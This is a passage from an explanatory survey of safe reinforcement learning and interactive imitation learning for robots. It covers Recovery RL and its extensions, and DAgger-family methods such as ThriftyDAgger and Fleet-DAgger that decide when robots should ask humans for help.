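where v(π, R) is how well the policy does if R is the true reward. The first term is its average performance across the possibilities. The second, the *conditional value at risk*, is its average over the worst ones. With α = 0.95, that means the worst 5% by probability. A user who sets λ to 1 gets a robot that cares only about the average, and lower values make it more cautious.

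In one simulation, a robot could cross a patch of ground that might hide mud or holes, or go around it. Crossing was slightly better on average but had a 5% chance of a very large penalty. With a high λ, the robot went straight across, and with a low λ, it took a longer path around almost all of the patch.

In another experiment, a robot had to learn to collect rubbish and avoid a grey border from only three pairs of ranked demonstrations. In those demonstrations, staying in the white area correlated with good behaviour but was not the goal. Two methods that settled on a single reward overvalued the white area. PG-BROIL also considered rewards that penalised white, and it collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. It spent 0.1 steps per episode in the grey border, compared with at least 1.2 for the others. Javed and colleagues reported PG-BROIL's results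 at its best λ, which may somewhat overstate its performance. Training also sometimes became unstable when λ was close to zero.

This is closer to asking whether a system's goals are acceptable. But the robot can only hedge among the rewards it considers, and in the rubbish task those depended on just three features: grey ground, white ground and rubbish. The formula came from an earlier method by Brown and others, *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), which worked only for problems with discrete states and actions and known dynamics. PG-BROIL extended it to continuous movement with unknown dynamics.

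### The ideas behind Recovery RL

Several parts of Recovery RL came from earlier work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, credits Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) for *shielding*, in which a separate module changes or rejects unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. It presents Recovery RL alongside shielding, as a way to learn the intervention. Thananjeyan and colleagues say the earlier shields they built on needed approximate knowledge of the robot's dynamics or precise knowledge of the constraints, while Recovery RL learns about both from data.

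The safety critic comes from SQRL, a method introduced in *Learning to be Safe* (2020). Krishnan Srinivasan and Chelsea Finn co-wrote both that paper and Recovery RL. SQRL uses the critic to train a single policy and to reject its riskier actions, sampling again until one passes. In a simulated walking task, the robot fell in only 1% of cases during learning. Recovery RL's main change was to use a separate policy for escaping danger.

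### Walking robots and self-driving cars

Google researchers used a similar pair of policies to teach four-legged robots to walk. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, state that Recovery RL inspired them. Two of them, Sehoon Ha and Jie Tan, had co-written the SQRL paper, so they had already worked with the safety critic.

They nevertheless replaced the critic. Their recovery policy takes over when simple measurements, such as height and tilt, show that the robot is close to falling. It returns control only when an approximate physics model predicts that the learning policy will keep the robot safe for a set number of steps. Like Recovery RL, their system records the learner's proposed action even when the robot takes a different one, but it also penalizes the learner each time the recovery policy takes over.

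Yang and colleagues tested Recovery RL as a baseline for their own method. In a simulated "catwalk" task, where the robot had to step close to an imaginary line, it fell 335 times during training with their method and 603 times with Recovery RL. The real robot didn't fall with either method during the first round of learning, but Recovery RL used the recovery policy in 75.6% of steps, compared with 6.8% for theirs, which left the robot little chance to learn the task. They attribute this to the critic, which they had pretrained in simulation on a policy that tried to cause as many violations as possible. Recovery RL doesn't require training data of that kind, so their implementation may account for some of the difference.

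The link to Nuro's self-driving software is the most direct. Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, including Balakrishna, say in *CIMRL* (2024) that they adapted Recovery RL. In their system, a separate model trained on human driving proposes several paths, the critic screens out the risky ones, and the task policy chooses among the rest. The recovery policy takes over only if no path is safe enough. They also gave less weight to rewarding but risky paths, to avoid abrupt changes near the risk threshold, and changed the training so that information about rare crashes would spread back through an episode faster.

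On a public driving simulator, the system had collisions in 16.8% of cases, while following the driving model's most probable path led to collisions in 41.3%. But the system left the road more often, in 21.7% of cases compared with 14.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning in similar simulated driving had a collision rate of 18.0%, so the safety mechanism probably explains a small part of the improvement. On Nuro's own set of 30,000 difficult scenes, the system had 18% fewer collisions than imitation alone, and the car got stuck 45% less often. Other road users in these tests didn't react to the car, which made some collisions hard to avoid.

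Booher and colleagues say the simulations made them confident enough to run the policies on public roads, but they give no crash or intervention rates from those roads. They also say Recovery RL lets them establish safety guarantees. The original method has no such guarantee, and a learned critic seems unlikely to provide one on busy streets.

### Later extensions and criticism

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) also describe the central idea of *Failure-Aware RL* as inspired by Recovery RL, and they reuse its way of marking violations. Their method, FARL, starts with a robot trained on demonstrations and is designed to improve it without causing failures that need a person's help. FARL replaces Recovery RL's critic with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen over the next few steps.

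They tested this change by putting Recovery RL's critic back into their system. Over a million simulated steps, the number of episodes with failures rose in all four tasks:

| Simulated task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pushing a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 32% |
| Kicking a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 92% |
| Pushing a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 25% |
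| Pushing an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 14% |

The difference in the vase task is small compared with the variation between runs. The test changed only the critic, so it doesn't compare FARL with Recovery RL as a whole. On a real robot arm, FARL had 73% fewer failures than Uni-O4, the learning method it builds on, which has no protection against failure. FARL still needs examples of failures, which people provided for the real robot by steering it into them. Li and colleagues add that "recovery" is a misleading name, since these methods mostly try to prevent failures rather than repair the damage afterwards.

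Another criticism is that Recovery RL may depend on a well-chosen threshold. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) found that SQRL's critic, which is learned in much the same way, largely identified the right safe states, but only with a suitable threshold. In the first block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL kept violations fairly low across a range of thresholds when they held the discount factor fixed. Across tasks, though, they used thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35 and discount factors from 0.5 to 0.85. Someone using the method on a new robot would probably have to tune both, and a bad setting could cause more collisions.

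Recovery RL's critic scores the combined behaviour of both policies, so its estimate of danger depends partly on how the task policy will behave later. *RECREG* (2026) instead estimates whether the backup policy could keep the robot safe from a given point on, so the robot can explore more widely as the backup policy improves.

Some recent systems are structured like Recovery RL, though it isn't clear that they derive from it. *SEVI* (2026) combines a task policy, a safety critic and a recovery policy on real robots, and trains the recovery policy on movements that people demonstrated near the point of failure. *SafeExplorer* (2026) addresses a problem from Recovery RL's block tasks, where the robot detected danger but couldn't escape it. It steers the main policy towards places where recovery is likely to work. In simulation, a four-legged robot with an unreliable recovery policy recovered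 91% of the time, compared with 70% without this steering.

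## Robots that ask humans for help, from one robot to a fleet

When Recovery RL's second policy can't get a robot out of danger, the robot could call a person. But this takes the person's time, and most of AUTOLAB's work on human help is about using less of it.

### Why small errors grow

Behaviour cloning trains a robot only on situations that its teacher reached. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain how this can cause one mistake to lead to many more. Suppose the cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the states the teacher visits. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the robot would make about Tε of them in a task of T steps. But one mistake can take the robot somewhere unfamiliar, where it may go wrong at every remaining step, so the upper limit on expected mistakes is T²ε. For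 a 100-step task and one mistake per 1,000 steps, the expected number is 0.1 if mistakes have no lasting effect and up to 10 if they do.

Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), came from Carnegie Mellon, not AUTOLAB. It first trains a policy on a teacher's demonstrations. The robot then runs that policy, and the teacher labels each state the robot visits with the action they would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the data, retrains the policy on all of it and repeats. The robot therefore learns what to do in the states its own errors lead to. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still presents the method as behaviour cloning with an added loop for collecting data.

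With DAgger, the expected loss from mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T², as long as the teacher could recover from any single wrong action within a few steps. If a wrong action, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone, the guarantee may be no better than behaviour cloning's. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, where mistakes are harmless. On a real robot, a half-trained policy can do damage, and a person has to label every state it reaches.

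### Laskey's two remedies

Michael Laskey, one of Goldberg's PhD students, worked on both problems with Goldberg and Anca Dragan. *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Laskey, 2018) describes SHIV, which reduces the labelling. SHIV estimates a boundary around the states already in the training data. States outside the boundary count as risky, and the robot asks for labels only in those states.

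While testing SHIV, Laskey found that people struggled with the labelling. They had to watch what the robot had done and specify what it should have done, without seeing where their correction would have led. When people taught a robot to push parts away from each other, labelling this way could make the resulting policy significantly worse.

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) therefore returned to ordinary demonstrations, but used software to add random noise to the commands while a person steered the robot. When the robot drifts off course, the person steers it back, so the recording includes a correction.

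The noise should resemble the errors that the trained robot will make. DART estimates these by training a first policy and measuring how far its commands differ from the person's. For a single command, such as left or right, the variance of the noise is

σ² = k × the average of (robot's command − person's command)².

The factor k allows for errors growing once the robot is in charge.

Four people used DART to teach a Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. With 40 demonstrations per person and k = 3, the policies succeeded 79% of the time on average, compared with 49% for behaviour cloning. With more noise (k = 6), the rate was 72%, perhaps because the robot became hard to steer. The study was small, and all four had experience in robotics.

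In simulation, with another program as the teacher, DART matched DAgger on four walking tasks. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid, DART's noise reduced the teacher's reward by only 5% during demonstrations. The policies that DAgger had to run during training earned over 80% less reward than the teacher, which could mean many falls on a real robot.

### When to call a person

DART's corrections all come before the robot starts work, so they don't help when it later encounters something new. In *HG-DAgger*, another method from outside the laboratory, a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary. This requires constant attention, so Hoque's methods have the robot ask for help.

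Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on the person as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of interventions, L is the time lost in switching and I is the length of each intervention. Suppose a switch costs 20 time steps. Ten interventions of 5 steps cost 10 × 25 = 250, while two interventions of 25 steps cost 2 × 45 = 90. The person performs 50 actions in both cases, but the second involves far less interruption.

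An earlier method, SafeDAgger, predicts how far the robot's next action would be from the person's and calls the person when the gap exceeds a threshold. Near the threshold, control can pass back and forth repeatedly. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reduces this switching by using two thresholds. The robot calls for help when the gap rises above the higher threshold and takes back control only once the gap falls below the lower one. LazyDAgger switched control about 60% less often than SafeDAgger. In a test with real fabric, it succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, while SafeDAgger succeeded in 2. LazyDAgger also adds noise to the person's actions, an idea that Hoque and colleagues credit to DART.

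But the size of the gap can be misleading. A robot moving through empty space can differ a lot from its teacher without harm, while a small difference can ruin a grasp. ThriftyDAgger replaces the predicted gap with two other reasons to ask for help:

- **Novelty.** The program trains several policies on different samples of the human data. If they propose very different actions, the state is probably unfamiliar.
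- **Risk.** A network estimates the discounted probability that the robot will finish the task, and risk is one minus that estimate. The equation has the same form as the one for Recovery RL's safety critic, with success in place of a violation.

Risk is meant to catch states that are familiar but difficult, such as a ring wedged against the peg it should slide over.

The user sets a budget, such as asking for help in 1% of time steps. The program then places each threshold so that only 1% of previously visited states exceed it. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty triggered a switch in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. Each rate was close to the budget, but their total was nearly twice the budget.

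After training with ThriftyDAgger on that task, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials. It succeeded in 57 when a person had decided when to intervene, 48 with LazyDAgger and 24 with SafeDAgger. Removing either novelty or risk reduced ThriftyDAgger's result to 49. However, ThriftyDAgger collected about 44 human actions per successful training episode, compared with 13 for LazyDAgger, so some of its advantage may come from more data.

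Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. Between calls for help, the participants played a card-matching game, which stood in for other work that needs concentration. If they had to decide for themselves when to intervene, they watched the robots instead of playing.

| Method | Robot successes | Card pairs found | Interventions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
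| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 7.9 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 10.0 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| Person decides | 5.1 | – | 10.6 |

Robot performance was 80% higher than with the next best method, and human performance, measured by the score in the card game, was 58% higher. The gaps are large for such a small study, but each session lasted only 350 time steps.

On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 trials, slightly more than the 10 of 15 when a person had chosen the interventions. Behaviour cloning never succeeded.

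### Sharing a few people among many robots

In a fleet, several robots may need help at once, and someone or something has to choose which to help. Hoque, Chen, Abbeel and colleagues call this setting *interactive fleet learning* in their 2022 paper *Fleet-DAgger*. N robots share one policy, and a smaller number of humans, M, help them. A human can steer a robot or, if it has violated a constraint and is stuck, reset it by hand. The data from steering goes into a common pool, so every robot learns from each correction.

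At each time step, an allocation rule fills in a table with N rows and M columns. A 1 means that a particular human is helping a particular robot, and every other entry is 0. No row or column may contain more than one 1. Fleet-DAgger is a family of such rules, all of which work in the same way:

1. Give every robot a priority score and rank the robots.
2. Leave a human in place if a reset is unfinished or the minimum time for an intervention has not passed.
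3. After that, let the human stay if the robot is still a high priority.
4. Send each free human to the highest-ranked robot that has no help. A robot with a score of zero gets none.

The members of the family differ only in how they calculate the score. Hoque and colleagues' version puts stuck robots first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots at risk of a violation. They estimate risk with Recovery RL's safety critic and, as in Recovery RL, pretrain it on recorded violations. Early in training, their rule ignores stuck robots, because an unskilled robot would soon get stuck again and a human produces more useful data by steering a robot than by freeing a stuck one.

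To compare rules, they introduced the *return on human effort*:

ROHE = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human actions).

The goal is to maximize its expected value. A human action is one time step of one person's help, and the 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose 10 humans look after 100 robots, and the robots earn a total reward of 9,000. With 999 human actions, the return is 0.1 × 9,000 / 1,000 = 0.9. With 4,499 human actions, it is 0.1 × 9,000 / 4,500 = 0.2.

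Like the success-to-violation ratio for Recovery RL, this measure can favour robots that achieve little. A fleet that earned a reward of only 100 with no help would score 10. The number of completed tasks therefore matters too, and Hoque and colleagues report it separately.

They ran 100 simulated robots with 10 "humans", which were fully trained policies. The three tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robot hand. With their rule, the robots completed more tasks than with any alternative, and the return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. The alternatives included random allocation and a version of ThriftyDAgger adapted to fleets, which they could test only on the cube task. On that task, their rule had a smaller advantage and needed more resets than the others. They suspect that the task was too hard for the robots to learn in the time available,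 so a robot that was reset could drop the cube again.

They also tried the method on four real arms that pushed blocks, with two people helping over the internet. Their rule was again the best, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that a person may choose either of two equally good pushes. The policies trained on that person's data then disagree, and the robot asks for help it doesn't need.

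The model also leaves out some difficulties of a real control room. It assumes that the robots are identical and that the humans are interchangeable, always know what is going on, and can switch between robots instantly, although LazyDAgger was developed to reduce the burden of switching.

### Supervisors with different habits

*IIFL* (2023), by Datta, Hoque and colleagues, drops the assumption that humans are interchangeable. If one person steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a policy that outputs a single action may learn the average and drive straight into the obstacle.

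They instead used a network that gives every possible action a score, called its *energy*, with lower scores for better actions. Left and right can then both score well, and the robot picks one. To measure uncertainty, they trained two such networks, with scores E₁ and E₂, and calculated

D = mean of (E₂ − E₁) over actions the first network favours + mean of (E₁ − E₂) over actions the second favours.

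D is large when each network rates the other's choices poorly. If both networks rate left and right as acceptable, D stays small and the robot doesn't ask a human for help.

A test in a simulated maze shows why a robot needs both the energy-based policy and human corrections. The demonstrations went around an obstacle on either side, and during testing a wind blew the robot off course. Ordinary behaviour cloning got stuck where the paths divided. The energy-based policy got past that point but couldn't recover from the wind, which was missing from its demonstrations. Neither ever reached the goal. IIFL, which trains the energy-based policy on human corrections as well, reached it in all 100 trials.

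In a test on four real robot arms, two people pushed a block around an obstacle, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise when both routes were equally long. IIFL averaged 36.3 completed pushes, compared with 7.0 for the earlier fleet method, and its return on human effort was 0.71, compared with 0.13. An energy-based policy that did not learn from interventions completed 20.3, so much of the improvement came from the new type of network. In a simulated cube-stacking task with four styles of grasp, IIFL had 26.7 successes and the earlier method had 7.0, but the policies in that task did not learn from the help they received.

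The new network takes 18 times as much computing time to train and 82 times as much to choose an action. Datta and colleagues still assume that every supervisor is close to optimal, so their method can handle supervisors who disagree but not ones who are bad at the task.

### Industry came first

Amazon, Waymo, Zoox and others were already using remote human help when Fleet-DAgger appeared, according to its opening sentence. In Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), Hoque writes that Waymo called this "fleet response" and Zoox "TeleGuidance". He argues that academics had paid the problem little attention, so companies had to devise their own rules for when a robot should give up control. He also lists Ambi Robotics among companies with robot fleets, but that doesn't show that Ambi uses Fleet-DAgger.

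The paper's contribution was a common name, a formal definition and free software for comparing allocation rules. Its research question had a precedent in a 2020 method by Swamy, Dragan and others, which Hoque and colleagues describe as the closest earlier work. That method learned from how one person supervised four robots, then used what it had learned to help the person supervise twelve.

AUTOLAB soon reused the work. Datta and colleagues ran their simulations on the Fleet-DAgger software. Another project, described in Hoque's thesis, used the four-arm experiment to test a system for connecting robots over the internet. The system reduced the communication time per step from 0.86 to 0.31 seconds. The thesis also describes IntervenGen, which turns 10 human interventions into 1,000 or more synthetic ones, so people have to correct the robot less often.

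Hoque thinks the main weakness of LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger is their rules for requesting help, because a learned model generally doesn't detect the situations it handles poorly.

A much larger project, Open X-Embodiment, addressed the assumption that the robots are identical. It trained robot foundation models on over a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. Hoque describes it as fleet learning with different kinds of robot. But Hoque was one of 173 authors from Google DeepMind and 33 academic laboratories, so the project is weak evidence of AUTOLAB's influence.

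EgoDex, Hoque's later work at Apple, shares the thesis's aim of collecting human examples on a much larger scale. But it records people without robots, which brings back the weakness of behaviour cloning that DAgger was designed to fix. A robot trained on the videos will still make mistakes that the people in them never had to correct.
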